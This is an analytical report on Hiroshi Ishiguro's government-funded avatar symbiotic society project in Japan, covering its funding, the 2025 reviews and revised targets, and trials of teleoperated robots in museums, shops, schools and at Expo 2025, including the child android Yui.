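# Hiroshi Ishiguro's avatar symbiotic society project

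## What the project promised and how the government has judged it

The avatar symbiotic society project builds robots and on-screen characters for people to operate from a distance. Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist at Osaka University, has led it since December 2020, when Osaka University (2020) announced its start. It belongs to the Moonshot Research and Development Program, through which the Japanese government funds unusually ambitious research with a horizon of 2050. The project falls under the first of the program's ten goals. The Cabinet Office's *Moonshot Goal 1* describes this goal in English as a society whose members "can be free from limitations of body, brain, space, and time" by 2050.

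Ishiguro had been working towards this for two decades. In *Cybernetic Avatar*, the project's own book, Ishiguro, Ueno and Tachibana (2025) trace the idea to a videoconferencing system on a mobile base that he presented in 1999. In 2006 he presented the first Geminoid, a remotely operated android (a robot built to look like a human being) modelled on himself. Around 2010 several start-ups were selling robot avatars, which companies and hospitals tried but gradually gave up. Ishiguro argues that society did not yet accept remote work and that the pandemic removed this obstacle. His explanation is only half convincing, because offices adopted remote work using video calls, which need no robot. The pandemic showed that there was demand for remote work, but not whether people want to use avatars for it.

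Ishiguro uses the term "cybernetic avatar" for a robot or computer-generated character that stands in for a person somewhere else. That person, the operator, can control the avatar over a network, which is called teleoperation. The person who talks with the avatar in person is the interlocutor. The project's avatars are meant to be semi-autonomous, with software running them most of the time and the operator taking over when needed. Ishiguro and his co-editors stress the Japanese word *jizai*, roughly "free", meaning that the avatar acts by itself but still follows its operator's intentions.

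The number of avatars one person can run depends mostly on how often the avatars need help. *The Realization of an Avatar-Symbiotic Society where Everyone can Perform Active Roles*, an early set of slides by Ishiguro, describes an imagined teacher of the future who lives in Hawaii and teaches mathematics and physics to pupils all over the world. Her avatars handle about 80% of the conversations alone. If each avatar needs her for a fifth of the time, she can run five at most, and fewer in practice because two pupils will sometimes get stuck at once. By the same arithmetic, software that works alone 90% of the time allows up to ten avatars per operator, and 99% allows up to a hundred.

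### Who decides and who pays

The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI), a cabinet body, sets the Moonshot goals and decides after five years whether each continues. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) runs Goal 1 and six others. JST appoints a programme director for each goal to put together a portfolio of projects, and selects project managers to run them. The director for Goal 1 is Norihiro Hagita of Osaka University of Arts, and Ishiguro is one of his seven project managers.

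The other six work on different things, including brain–machine interfaces, sensor capsules for the gut, engineered immune cells, wireless networks and certification. Officials call many of these cybernetic avatars too, so a figure for Goal 1 as a whole may have little to do with Ishiguro's work. His share of the goal is narrower than its slogan. In *実施状況報告書 2024年度版*, the project's report for fiscal 2024, he undertook mainly to free people from limits of space and time, leaving those of body and brain largely to his colleagues.

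The published accounts give no budget for the project. Research spending from the Moonshot money that JST manages came to 36.6 billion yen in the year to March 2025, according to the annual report by the science ministry (MEXT), *国立研究開発法人科学技術振興機構令和６年度特定公募型研究開発業務（ムーンショット型研究開発）に関する報告書及び同報告書に付する文部科学大臣の意見* (2025). That covers seven goals and 56 projects, or some 650 million yen per project on average, though the average is a poor guide to what a larger project receives. JST's public notice of May 2025, *革新的研究開発推進基金補助金交付要綱第５条に基づく公表事項* (2025), puts the fund at 315.5 billion yen, which is all the money the government had paid in since 2019. About 201.5 billion yen remained at the end of March 2025.

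### The promises

Much of the language around the "avatar symbiotic society" is too general to be right or wrong. But JST attached dates to some of it on its project page, JST's *The Realization of an Avatar-Symbiotic Society where Everyone Can Perform Active Roles*, and those claims can be checked:

- **By 2025:** housewives, househusbands, older people and people with disabilities take part in social life by operating avatars in an open place such as a public facility or the Osaka Expo. They hold friendly conversations there, and the avatars coordinate with one another and adapt to the interlocutor's age, gender, nationality or disability.
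- **By 2030, in emergencies:** a large "remote mutual aid society" exists. In a disaster or a pandemic, specialists send avatars to places that are hard to reach and quickly establish the extent of the damage or the infection.
- **By 2030, in daily life:** professionals in law, medicine, nursing care and education operate half-automated avatars to watch over people who live alone. Older and disabled people get care, advice, help with movement and help with learning anywhere, at any time.

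Ishiguro had gone further in his slides, where the goals for 2025 included an end to the shortage of childcare places, employment for older people and homemakers, and a society resistant to infectious disease.

Ishiguro has continued to make similarly large claims in public. The "la Caixa" Foundation's *Hiroshi Ishiguro* (2025) reports a lecture in Barcelona where he argued that avatars would enlarge Japan's shrinking workforce by letting older adults, disabled people and carers work from home. He also said that doctors would use avatars to treat patients in remote places, and that pupils, who now all get the same lesson at the same pace, would get something closer to a private tutor. In the project's book, he adds that a doctor could use an avatar to examine a patient with a cold at home, and that a small city hospital could borrow enough specialists this way to work as well as a general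 hospital. The only figure he gave in Barcelona to support his claims came from a shop with 21 employees, where an on-screen avatar ranked sixth in sales.

These claims need different kinds of evidence. A good demonstration at a fair is enough to meet most of the 2025 milestone, which describes something people can do. Showing that avatars enlarge a workforce or let a small hospital match a large one would require employment figures or comparisons of treatment.

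### The reviews of 2025

JST held its five-year review of the seven projects on 29 and 30 August 2025. In the published result, *令和7年度プロジェクト外部評価（中間評価）について（目標1）*, JST gave Ishiguro's project the top grade, S, which means that the project carried out a sound plan and achieved more than expected. Four of the seven projects received an S. To support the grade, the reviewers cited 94 trials of how people accept avatars, a platform that had run a cumulative 1,000 avatars, and more than 18,000 performances over more than 180 days at Ishiguro's pavilion at Expo 2025 in Osaka. They also credited the project with techniques that let one operator run several avatars and several operators share one, technical specifications published through an international standards body, and a sales trial in Dubai.

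The trials had numbered 74 a year earlier, according to Hagita (2026), in *目標１「2050年までに、人が身体、脳、空間、時間の制約から解放された社会を実現」戦略推進会議*. They cover customer service, medicine and education, but their number does not measure how well they worked. The Expo figure is good evidence of endurance. *サイバネティックアバターによる大阪・関西万博での長期実証実験*, from ATR, the research institute that ran the trial, gives its full length as 184 days, during which avatars guided visitors through the pavilion. The 18,000 performances average nearly a hundred a day, all in front of the public. Few research robots have worked so long outside a laboratory, though this does not show that visitors needed them.

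The 1,000 avatars that JST's reviewers reported were a cumulative total across different tasks and places. Three months later, CSTI's draft evaluation, *ムーンショット型研究開発制度５年目評価について（案）（目標１）* (2025), described the same platform as able to connect and operate more than 100 avatars at once on different tasks, and 1,000 in simulation. The lower figure is the better guide to how many real machines the platform had operated at one time.

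None of these figures shows how many people confined to their homes had begun to take part in social life, which was the aim of the 2025 milestone. The best numbers on that come from a neighbouring project run by Kouta Minamizawa of Keio University, who works with a Tokyo café where people with severe disabilities serve customers through robots. JST counted 180 disabled operators and more than 160,000 visitors at the café and its travelling versions. Minamizawa's project received an A, the grade below Ishiguro's.

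The S is best read as an informed opinion from inside the programme, although JST calls the exercise an external evaluation. Under JST's rules, the programme director is the assessor, with advisers to help him. Hagita therefore graded projects that he had chosen and supervised, and JST later judged his management partly by how they had done. Twelve others sat on the panel with him, some of whom had ties to the work. Hideyuki Tokuda is president of the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, which employs one of the researchers on Ishiguro's project. Hiroaki Kitano heads Sony Computer Science Laboratories, and a researcher from Sony Group works on the project's field trials. The panel was still willing to criticise a project linked to one of its members. It gave an A to another of the seven projects, which is run from Tokuda's institute, but complained that the project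 had no adequate overall design for the next five years and told the team to bring in new people.

JST's *令和7年度プログラム外部評価（中間評価）について（目標1）* (2026) reports a more independent review of Goal 1 as a whole. Eight outside experts, three of them from institutions in Italy and Singapore, met on 23 September 2025 to assess technical questions, and JST's governing committee followed on 27 November. The reviewers were even more favourable than Hagita. They found that Goal 1 had met all its milestones for 2025 and that its results were far above expectations, and they thought it no exaggeration to call Japan's lead over other countries outstanding. They also asked the programme to explain to the general public how avatars would raise productivity. The lack of such an explanation after five years is a serious gap, because higher productivity is one of the two social benefits that Hagita's programme is meant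 to deliver. The review also covers brain implants and immune cells along with Ishiguro's robots, so it is not a substitute for an outside review of his project.

### The new target for 2030

CSTI planned to take its decision on 28 November 2025, the day after the governing committee met. It kept Goal 1 alive but rewrote the targets for 2030. The 2050 targets stayed as they were. The first of the 2030 targets is the one that bears most directly on Ishiguro's work, and almost every term in it changed:

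| | Old target for 2030 | New target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | One person | Several people |
| Machines | Ten or more avatars | Ten or more avatars or robots |
| Work | One task | Several tasks |
| Required performance | The same speed and accuracy as with one avatar | None stated |
| Purpose | None stated | Anyone can take part in diverse social activities |
| Infrastructure | Whatever the operation needs | Whatever use in society needs, with safety, security and reliability |

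CSTI called this an upward revision in its one-page summary for the meeting, *ムーンショット型研究開発制度の進捗状況等の評価について* (2025). The new target is more ambitious in scope, because several operators sharing a mixed group of machines across several jobs face coordination problems that a single operator with ten identical avatars does not have, and because the safety requirement is new.

The new target is a weaker test, though. The project would have missed the old target if an operator with ten avatars worked more slowly or made more mistakes than an operator with one. The new wording drops that comparison. It also drops the ratio of avatars to people, on which any saving of labour depends. Taken literally, the new target would be met by ten people who each steer one robot.

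It is also unclear whether the project had already met the old target. CSTI credited the programme with a demonstration in which one person operated 20 avatars on a simple task, twice the number required, but it gave no figures for speed or accuracy.

The council dropped another 2030 target altogether, which was to let anyone who wished enhance their physical, cognitive and perceptual abilities for particular tasks. It replaced this with three narrower targets. Two concern brain–machine interfaces and devices inside the body. Ishiguro and Minamizawa are responsible for the third, which is to show that people can work remotely through avatars or robots that converse, grasp and move better, and to develop an avatar that would attract private investment.

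CSTI's reason for all this was that generative AI had advanced quickly since it set the goal, and that companies in the United States, China and elsewhere were developing humanoid robots that run on AI. The council expects avatars and AI robots to complement each other in easing labour shortages and caring for older people, and it did not conclude that remote operators had become unnecessary. It also noted that businesses were already adopting avatars for guidance and customer service. But it told the programme to move faster and to work more closely with Goal 3, the Moonshot goal for autonomous robots.

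CSTI also required the programme to set benchmarks that allow comparison with work in Japan and abroad, specify the technical level it would reach in its eighth and tenth years, and find ways to raise private money and spin off companies. The demand for benchmarks is hard to reconcile with the previous summer's grades, because international comparison was already among JST's criteria for judging progress, yet the council evidently saw no adequate way to make that comparison. CSTI also wanted the projects' leaders, who include Ishiguro (born in 1963), to hand over by the eighth-year review at the latest to a generation able to carry on the research after the programme ends.

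### The plan of March 2026

Hagita answered on 5 March 2026 with a plan for the second five years. He confirmed that CSTI had decided to continue Goal 1, and he marked two of the seven projects, Ishiguro's and the one on brain–machine interfaces, for acceleration. Ishiguro became lead manager for remote work through avatars and for the shared avatar infrastructure, on which all seven managers work. He also has supporting roles in the brain and in-body targets. Lead managers and tasks that cut across projects get priority in funding. These tasks are to receive about 35% of the total, though Hagita gave no sums in yen.

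The new milestones are commercial. By 2028, several operators with several avatars should be able to raise productivity in fields such as finance, retail and property, while the programme's sensors monitor their health. By 2030, two commercial services should be running, one for people who want to work through avatars and one for people who need help to live independently. The second service retains part of the original promise to watch over people who live alone. The plan's milestones don't include the remote mutual aid society for disasters. The plan now emphasises manufacturing instead, with Murata Machinery and Mitsubishi Motors as possible partners. Hagita gives the example of clean rooms, where getting in and out can take workers more than half an hour.

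The programme had some success in attracting private money. Old and new start-ups connected with Goal 1 had raised more than 10 billion yen, and the business consortium around Ishiguro's project had grown from 145 members in November 2024 to 179 in February 2026. Ishiguro's own company, AVITA, is bringing avatar service into convenience stores, so he also has a commercial stake in the technology he develops with public funds.

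The answers on benchmarks and succession were less substantial. Hagita promised a broad set of benchmarks for dialogue, physical tasks, brain interfaces and in-body devices. In January 2026 the programme held a workshop on them at the Sant'Anna school in Pisa, the home institution of one of the eight outside experts. He cited international competitions as evidence of the quality of Ishiguro's work so far. The results included first place in 2023 for a system that follows spoken or written instructions and third place among 51 teams in 2025 for cleaning up speech. These competitions compare components and do not measure how well one person runs ten avatars. The succession plan is to train young researchers on the job in running a large project and have them build contacts with foreign colleagues in their thirties and early forties, but it does not name any successors.

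At least one group in Ishiguro's project has set itself a much harder target than CSTI's. Tadahiro Taniguchi leads the project's work on coordinating avatars. His laboratory's recruitment notice of December 2025, Kyoto University's *フィジカルAI、VLA、集合的予測符号化による「超ダイバーシティCA環境」の実現* (2025), describes a system in which one operator runs 100 avatars of at least ten body types while software does 99% of the work. A demonstration with software doing 90% of the work is due in 2028. The laboratory tells applicants that, in this team's context, they may read "cybernetic avatar" simply as "AI robot".

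## One operator and several robots: trials in shops and public venues

One person can run several robots only if software does most of the talking and the operator can join a conversation halfway through without making the other person start again. Long before the project began, Shiomi, Sakamoto and colleagues, including Ishiguro and Hagita, described a robot that detected situations it could not handle and called an operator (*Field Trial of a Networked Robot at a Train Station*, 2011). The project has since raised the number of robots per operator and uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for much of the routine conversation.

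### How an operator takes over

Software starts the conversation. At Nifrel, an Osaka museum that combines an aquarium with a zoo, the project used a language model to generate the robot's explanations from facts about the animals and information about what the visitor was looking at. In the project's report for fiscal 2024, Tatsuya Kawahara's group at Kyoto University says that software is meant to give standard introductions and answers, while a person builds rapport and handles whatever the software answers badly.

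The next step is to detect dialogue breakdowns, when the automatic conversation fails because the robot misheard or gave an unfitting reply. Ishiguro's laboratory built a detector that alerts the operator and displays the reason for the failure. Often the robot doesn't detect that anyone has spoken. Another Osaka group examined 4,449 stretches of visitors' speech from a public event and found that Google's speech recognition had missed 1,582 of them, more than a third. The group's own detector identified 97% of the missed stretches as speech, which shows that a visitor needs an answer, though not what the visitor said. Ishiguro's team tested the breakdown alert at Nifrel and judged it useful, but did not report how often it raised false alarms, each of which takes the operator away from another robot.

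The operator then needs to know what has happened so far. Ryuichiro Higashinaka's group at Nagoya University uses a language model to rewrite the conversation as one less than 30% as long. To test these summaries, the researchers asked online workers to read them and write the robot's next line, and asked other workers to rate the lines. The lines were rated about as good as those based on the full transcript, and in conversations about animals they fitted the context better. However, the workers writing them did not have a visitor waiting for a reply. In a separate test with 13 older operators, on-screen advice made tasks such as product searches 1.7 times faster on average, but some operators were too absorbed in the conversation to notice the advice.

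The fullest account of the takeover itself comes from Sakai, Kawata and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Dialogue Services Using Multiple Semiautonomous Robots in Multiple Locations*. They put two small tabletop robots in each of two booths near the Nifrel exit, where the robots recommended souvenirs. The second robot in each booth is there partly to buy the operator time. A conversation ran as follows:

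1. The robots asked the visitor about the animals and the visitor's tastes. Software picked three souvenirs and displayed them to the operator beside a table of the conversation so far.
2. The operator chose one souvenir and pressed a button to request control. If the operator did nothing within a time limit, the robots made a recommendation themselves.
3. The robots talked to each other. One recalled something the visitor liked and asked the other to suggest a suitable product, which gave the operator an opening line.
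4. The operator's microphone switched on and the operator spoke through the second robot, in an altered voice. Buttons made the first robot ask helpful questions, for instance about the price.
5. The operator pressed another button to stop, and the software carried on.

The time limit is sensible because it gives the visitor a weaker recommendation, instead of a silent robot, when the operator is busy elsewhere.

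### How the platform assigns operators

When several operators cover several sites, ATR's platform also assigns them to robots. It keeps one database of avatars, with their locations and the services they can offer, and another of operators. The operator database records whether each person can serve customers in their own voice, an altered voice or both. It also records whether they can work from a moving robot's camera, because the picture makes some people motion-sick. In September 2024 ATR registered 29 operators and, according to the project's report, confirmed that the platform assigned them correctly.

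A supervisor's screen shows how busy each operator is and the network delay for each avatar, measured as the time a signal takes to travel to the platform and back. The supervisor needs both because even an idle operator can do little with a robot on a slow connection. The platform can also hide bystanders' faces from the operator.

ATR is also trying to lighten the operator's work. One of its groups has a system that stores records of past situations and suggests actions when a similar one comes up. In a simulator where one person ran five avatars, these suggestions reduced the number of operations and the effort operators reported.

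### When two robots need help at once

Requests for help will sometimes overlap. Suppose, for illustration, that one operator has six robots and each needs help 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that none needs help at a given moment is 0.9⁶, or 53%, and the chance that exactly one does is 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵, or 35%. About 11% of the time, two or more need help at once, so at least one has to wait.

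If each robot needs help 30% of the time, the figure rises to about 58%. An average of 1.8 robots then need help at any moment, which is more than one operator can serve however well the requests are spaced. If two operators share the six robots, a robot has to wait only when three or more need help at once, which happens 1.6% of the time in the first case and 26% in the second.

A noisy school party or a network fault affects several robots at once. Because real failures aren't independent, these figures underestimate how many visitors are left waiting.

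Sakai and colleagues propose estimating the limit with the Erlang C formula, which telephone engineers use to work out how often callers will have to wait. They did not do the calculation, but their data allow a rough one. In the busiest hour the two booths held 17 conversations, and a takeover occupied the operator for 81 seconds on average. Entering every conversation would therefore have taken the operator 23 minutes. Four equally busy booths would take 46 minutes, and by the formula about three in four requests would have to wait, or somewhat fewer because a booth that is already waiting can't make a second request. Six booths would require 69 minutes of work per hour, so one operator could run them only if the software needed much less help than in this trial.

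### What the trials measured

Of the trials in this section, only two compared the robots with anything else:

| Trial | Operators and avatars | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarket, published 2022 | Teleoperated robot promoting products | The shop on ordinary days |
| Nifrel souvenirs, November 2021 | One operator, two booths with two robots each | The same robots without an operator |
| Avatar Land, September 2024 | 29 registered operators, 47 avatars | None reported |
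| Nifrel mobile robot, late 2024 | One robot, operator on call | None reported |
| Nifrel fixed robots, fiscal 2024 | One operator, six robots | None reported |
| Dubai shop, February 2025 | One operator, ten avatars | None reported |
| Lawson convenience store, fiscal 2024 | Two robots chatting with customers | None reported |

The souvenir trial, the most informative of them, ran for 13 days with 708 visitors. Sakai and colleagues analysed the answers of 391 visitors, of whom 178 had received a recommendation from an operator and 213 from the robots alone. Those who dealt with an operator expressed a stronger wish to buy. Their ratings also gave the robots a higher net promoter score, a business measure based on how likely people are to recommend something to a friend. The score was higher because fewer of them gave low marks and more gave middling ones.

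The operator made no significant difference to how visitors rated their satisfaction, how well the robots understood them, or how natural or intrusive the recommendation was. The researchers nevertheless report higher satisfaction, based on the promoter score. They suggest that visitors enjoyed talking to a robot and having their picture taken so much that the recommendation hardly affected their satisfaction ratings. They did not measure sales.

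The researchers chose at random whether the robots would have an operator, but they switched a conversation to the automatic condition when the operator could not manage it. Some of the awkward or busy moments may therefore have worsened the results for the robots working alone. Such moments were common. When both booths were occupied and the operator had finished in one, she failed to start the recommendation in the other 46 times out of 194 (24%), because of network trouble or lack of time.

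The supermarket trial also showed that a customer's wish to buy is a poor measure of actual purchases. JST's *Human beings can be free from limitations of their bodies and space* (2022) reports that in this trial, run by Ishiguro's university laboratory and the internet company CyberAgent, the share of customers who stopped rose by 139% when the robot was there, but this did not lead to more purchases. JST concedes that neither this trial nor similar ones at a nursery school and an amusement park compared the robots with staff serving people face to face, and it calls the evidence insufficient for a rigorous conclusion.

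The later trials used better software but were less well designed. Higashinaka's group put a mobile robot in Nifrel for 28 days, from 25 November to 22 December 2024. According to the project's report, visitors rated their satisfaction 5 or more out of 7 in 50 of 65 rated conversations (77%). That is a good score, but it comes from little more than two rated conversations a day, and the souvenir trial suggests that people rate an encounter with a robot highly whatever it recommends. The operator was supposed to step in only when necessary and supplied under 30% of the robot's utterances. If the figure was close to 30%, the robot still needed substantial help.

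In another Nifrel trial, one operator ran six fixed robots with help from the breakdown alert and successfully guided visitors. The same report describes an interface for two operators and six robots, which was also tested at the museum.

Avatar Land, held from 10 to 29 September 2024, was much larger. The project offered guidance, reception and other services at Grand Green Osaka, a new complex near Osaka's main station, and at another complex in Tokyo. It used 47 avatars: 23 fixed robots, 8 mobile robots and 16 on-screen characters. People operated them from five places, including a hospital in Nagasaki where the operators were psychiatric patients. More than 5,200 visitors tried the avatars. The event showed that the platform could run different machines in two cities at once, but it is weaker evidence that the platform saves labour. There were 29 registered operators, or only 1.6 avatars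 per operator, although the operators need not all have worked at the same time.

In one demonstration, a single person controlled robots in 15 places, but the project has not published how long visitors waited or how many conversations failed. In a smaller test at the same complex, two operators shared four stations, each with a fixed robot, and could send a mobile robot to help where necessary. The researchers deliberately caused problems. The operators, hired through a temporary staffing agency, dealt with all of them, and every visitor received the full service. The test involved only two stations per operator, but at that level ordinary workers can evidently do the job.

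In Dubai, one operator used ten avatars to guide customers around a branch of the Japanese discount chain Daiso in the City Centre Deira mall. The trial was part of an agreement between Osaka University and the Dubai Future Lab. One aim of the agreement, according to ATR's *The Ishiguro Project*, is to use a language model to let one person control several avatars. Ten is the number in the Japanese government's original target for 2030. The project reports only that the operator could provide the service, and gives no figures for speed, accuracy or sales.

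Researchers and Ishiguro's company AVITA put pairs of small robots in the seating area of a Lawson convenience store at Grand Green Osaka to chat with customers and collect their stories for later conversations. The evidence that retelling these stories makes the robots seem more sympathetic comes from a preliminary laboratory experiment rather than the shop. AVITA also supplies on-screen avatars for a remote service that the telecoms company KDDI has introduced at Lawson and in its own phone shops (KDDI, 2026). This service is the closest to regular commercial use, though KDDI's announcement includes no sales figures or staffing ratios.

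### Does one operator for six robots cost a sixth?

Higashinaka's group claims to have cut the cost of control by at least 70% in both of its Nifrel trials. The project's report bases the claim for the mobile robot on the operator having supplied less than 30% of the utterances. For the fixed robots, one operator ran six, so the cost was one-sixth, or 16.7%.

Both calculations measure the operator's effort, not the museum's spending. An operator who supplies 30% of one robot's lines still has to be available for the whole shift, so the museum saves nothing unless that person can do other work between lines. The one-sixth figure accounts for sharing the operator's time, but leaves out the cost of the robots, software, set-up and on-site staff.

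The trials took a lot of work besides operating the robots. Before the souvenir trial, a museum employee chose 19 products and described each one, a researcher wrote the robots' lines about them, and members of the laboratory recorded every line that one of the robots might need. Another person sorted random sets of items 200 times, at about a minute each, so that the software could estimate which products would suit which visitors. During the trial, hired staff printed photo stickers. At Avatar Land, staff guided visitors and explained the demonstrations. Language models should reduce the work of writing scripts, though someone still has to supply and check the facts.

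If six robots need one operator and one attendant on the same wage, the museum pays two wages instead of six, or one-third of the wage bill. With two operators, as in the group's other interface, it pays three wages, or half. These figures exclude the equipment and assume that the museum would otherwise have employed six people. A museum that would have employed one guide, or put up better signs, saves nothing. To establish a saving, the project would have to report how many visitors it served per paid hour and compare this with ordinary staff.

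### What the operator is still for

As the software improves, it becomes harder to explain why the robots need a human operator. Kawahara's group compared its automatic system with a human operator in conversations that call for empathy, such as consultations, and participants rated the two similarly for interest and empathy. The project's report gives neither the scores nor the number of participants, so the difference between the system and the operator could still matter. Even so, the result is striking because in earlier studies cited by Sakai and colleagues, software matched people at basic responses, such as showing that it was listening, but fell short on empathy.

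The researchers' own 2021 trial is the best evidence in this section that an operator helps, but it is out of date because its robots matched keywords and filled in templates. The 2024 Nifrel trials used a language model but did not test the robots without an operator.

Part of the project has already tested robots without a remote operator. In one demonstration at Avatar Land, three robots fetched objects in a mock home autonomously. El Hafi, Onishi and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 333 visitors to the demonstration, out of 2,285 people who filled in the event's questionnaire, in *Public Evaluation on Potential Social Impacts of Fully Autonomous Cybernetic Avatars*. Of the 333, 74.7% said they would use such avatars in daily life, though almost half of these only "if conditions are right". Another 21% were undecided, and eight people (2.4%) did not want to use them.

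The survey is evidence of little more than a general interest in household robots. The researchers conclude that reliability was the main worry, but they asked only the eight refusers for their reasons, and three of those ticked "Could not use well". The questionnaire that El Hafi and colleagues published marks the exhibit as viewing only, so nobody had used the robots. The robots were also less independent than the paper's title suggests. To make the demonstration dependable, the team had already loaded the user's gesture and instruction, recorded the objects' positions by hand and worked out the division of tasks. The questionnaire put the same questions about all 11 demonstrations, so the researchers could have compared autonomous avatars with teleoperated ones, but their paper reports attitudes only to the autonomous robots.

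In March 2026 AVITA agreed with KDDI to develop a customer-service humanoid based on a design by Ishiguro, and the companies planned to begin trials in commercial premises that autumn. KDDI will provide the network for remote control, but the partners also intend to record what the robots see and how they move while serving customers, and to use the data to make them more autonomous. By July they had built Google's Gemini model into the humanoid and planned to demonstrate it in Tokyo at the end of the month, as reported in Telecompaper's *KDDI and Avita integrate Gemini AI model into jointly developed humanoid* (2026).

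Researchers in the project disagree about what the operator is for. Kawahara says operators build relationships and handle difficult replies, but his own results have begun to undermine this view. A group at Keio University argues that in homes and hospitals society expects a person to approve certain actions, keep watch and take over in an emergency. This argument is stronger because it depends on who should be responsible, not on what software can do, but it makes the operator a supervisor who rarely speaks. In his plan for the second five years, Hagita proposes sharing teleoperation data with the Moonshot programme for autonomous robots, which would give operators a third role in helping to train machines that might replace them.

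Hagita's main answer is that avatars exist so that more people can work and take part. One of his two measures of success is the number of people who use avatars, including those over 65 and those working from abroad. This conflicts with the savings claimed at Nifrel, since a shop that replaces six operators with one becomes more productive but gives work to five fewer people. Both aims are achievable only if the number of robots in service grows faster than the number each operator can run.

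## One person through one robot: androids, schools and clinics

In shops and museums, the project tries to use as little of the operator's time as possible. When a doctor, a patient or a schoolchild wants to be present somewhere else, one person instead gives one robot their full attention. The robot then has to create co-presence, the feeling that a distant person is in the same room, and do so better than a video call, which costs almost nothing.

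The project's most elaborate attempt is Yui, a childlike android 120 cm tall from Yoshihiro Nakata's laboratory at the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo. *Cybernetic Android Avatar "Yui"* (Shinkawa, Nakajima and colleagues, 2026) describes the robot and three studies of it. The team wanted to combine two kinds of research. Builders of androids such as Ishiguro's Geminoid had concentrated on what the person talking to the robot sees, and usually left the operator at a desktop screen. Other teleoperated robots were built with more attention to the operator's experience and less to the face. For example, NimbRo, which won an international competition for robot avatars, has a flat screen for a face.

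### How Yui carries a person's presence

The operator wears a Meta Quest Pro, a commercial virtual-reality headset that tracks the eyes, face, head and hands. Software converts the tracking data into commands for Yui's 55 degrees of freedom, or independent movements. The eyes and face have 18, the neck 3, the arms 14, the wrists and hands 14, the waist 3, and the knee and wheels 3.

- **Face:** the headset describes the operator's expression as 63 numbers between 0 and 1. The researchers adjusted by hand how these numbers drive 15 facial motors. Some motors move the skin differently depending on which way they turn, so the 15 motors produce 22 different movements.
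- **Eyes and head:** Yui copies the angles of the operator's gaze and head.
- **Hands:** the software calculates how far each finger is bent and bends Yui's finger by the same proportion.
- **Arms and waist:** from the positions of the operator's head and wrists, the software calculates the joint angles that give Yui a similar posture.

A speaker on Yui's base plays the operator's voice, slightly raised in pitch to suit the childlike body. Cameras in Yui's eyes and microphones in its ears send stereo video and sound to the headset, which surrounds the operator with the view.

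The public trials used a reduced version. To keep the connection stable, the researchers sent video from only one of the robot's eyes, so operators had no stereoscopic depth. For safety, they did not let operators drive the robot.

In laboratory measurements, the picture from Yui took 0.45 seconds to reach the operator and the sound took 0.34. In the other direction, Yui's jaw followed the operator's after 0.38 seconds and its arm after 0.87, but the voice took 1.12 seconds, probably because of the processing that alters it. Yui's mouth therefore moves about three-quarters of a second before the words come out. Because the sound is delayed both ways, someone who asks Yui a question waits almost 1.5 seconds longer for the answer than in a face-to-face conversation.

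A simpler mode needs only a webcam, a monitor and an audio headset. Software tracks the operator's expression and head position through the webcam, and Yui moves its head and face while its arms, hands and waist stay still. The researchers developed this mode for people who can't wear the virtual-reality headset, including children under ten, whose use of it is restricted for health reasons.

Adjusting the face by hand doesn't guarantee that Yui shows the expression the operator intends. Nakata's group has also tried having Yui make random expressions for operators to imitate, so that a neural network could learn which motor commands matched which human face. The group compared this method with the old one but did not give the result in the project's fiscal 2024 report.

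### Six months at the Expo

The laboratory built two Yuis for Expo 2025 and placed one at a time near the exit of Ishiguro's pavilion, where it said goodbye to visitors from behind a rope. Together they ran for about 1,131 hours over 113 of the Expo's 184 days (61%), or about ten hours a day. The researchers closed the exhibit on some days because of faults or because it was raining and the area was open to the outdoors. Serious failures stopped it for several days at a time. In the last two weeks, the batteries could no longer last a full day, and Yui ran on external power.

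Most of the time nobody was controlling Yui live, because the researchers found this impractical for some eleven hours a day over six months. Yui instead repeated speech and gestures that trained operators had recorded in advance. The paper calls this "autonomous playback mode", although the software was only replaying the operators' performance. An operator took over for special guests and journalists, or when one happened to be available.

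Shinkawa and colleagues do not say for how many of the 1,131 hours a person controlled the android live. The total is good evidence that a complicated android can survive a long public exhibition if engineers are there to repair it, but little evidence of whether a person can appear through one all day. The researchers conclude that relying on human operators alone costs too much and is too much work, and they recommend switching between live control and automatic operation. The labour problem is worse here than in the shop trials because each robot needs its own operator.

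The team did not give visitors a questionnaire, citing ethical and operational constraints. It observed that people approached Yui, responded to its gestures, took photographs and often talked with the operator when one was connected. The researchers take this as a sign of social acceptance, but people may photograph a robot at a world's fair out of curiosity alone.

In their review of Goal 1, JST's outside experts wrote that the pavilion had demonstrated advanced teleoperation of humanlike avatars, a result they called unparalleled in the world. Hagita included the same praise in his March 2026 presentation. Yui's record gives this claim little support, because Yui ran mainly in playback mode.

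The Yui paper, however, covers only one of the pavilion's avatars. ATR also ran mobile guide robots there, with one operator for either two or seven robots. People who could not come to the Expo could tour the pavilion through a robot's camera, and ATR's *The “Avatar Symbiotic Society” project, Social Field Experiment” at the EXPO 2025* (2025) reports more than 11,000 viewers. The reviewers may have had other machines in mind, but they did not name them or state how much of the operation was live. JST cited 18,000 performances for the project's S grade, but that figure does not show how much was live either.

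### A conversation between two schools

The second study used the webcam mode. During a special class, children aged eight and nine in Chofu, Tokyo, spoke through Yui to children aged eight to ten in Kanazawa, about 280 km away. A few pupils chosen in advance took turns talking one to one, asking each other about their interests and daily school life. The children in Tokyo had two monitors showing Yui's view of the other classroom and their own face beside Yui's, so they could see the robot copying them.

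The evidence is the researchers' observations and the comments that the Tokyo teacher collected. One child found it amazing that Yui could move on their behalf. Some of the young operators were confused because the robot did not copy their body movements. The study shows that children of this age can use the system with some instruction, though they could have had the same conversation by video call. The published comments come only from the operators' side, so they don't show whether the Kanazawa children felt that a child from Tokyo was in their classroom.

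### Two minutes with Yui

The third study is the only one of the three with numbers on co-presence. The researchers recruited adults at a public event in Kanazawa and paired them up. One put on the virtual-reality headset, the other stood about a metre from Yui in a separate room, and they talked freely for about two minutes. The analysis covers 52 operators and 49 interlocutors. (The paper gives a total of 108, which does not match these groups.) Each answered on a seven-point scale, and the table counts every answer above or below the midpoint:

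| | Operators | Interlocutors |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the other person was in the same space | 69.2% | 87.8% |
| Did not feel this | 11.5% | 8.2% |
| Found it better than a video call | 55.8% | 69.4% |
| Found it worse than a video call | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| Would like to use such an avatar | 90.4% | 83.7% |
| Would not like to | 3.8% | 2.0% |

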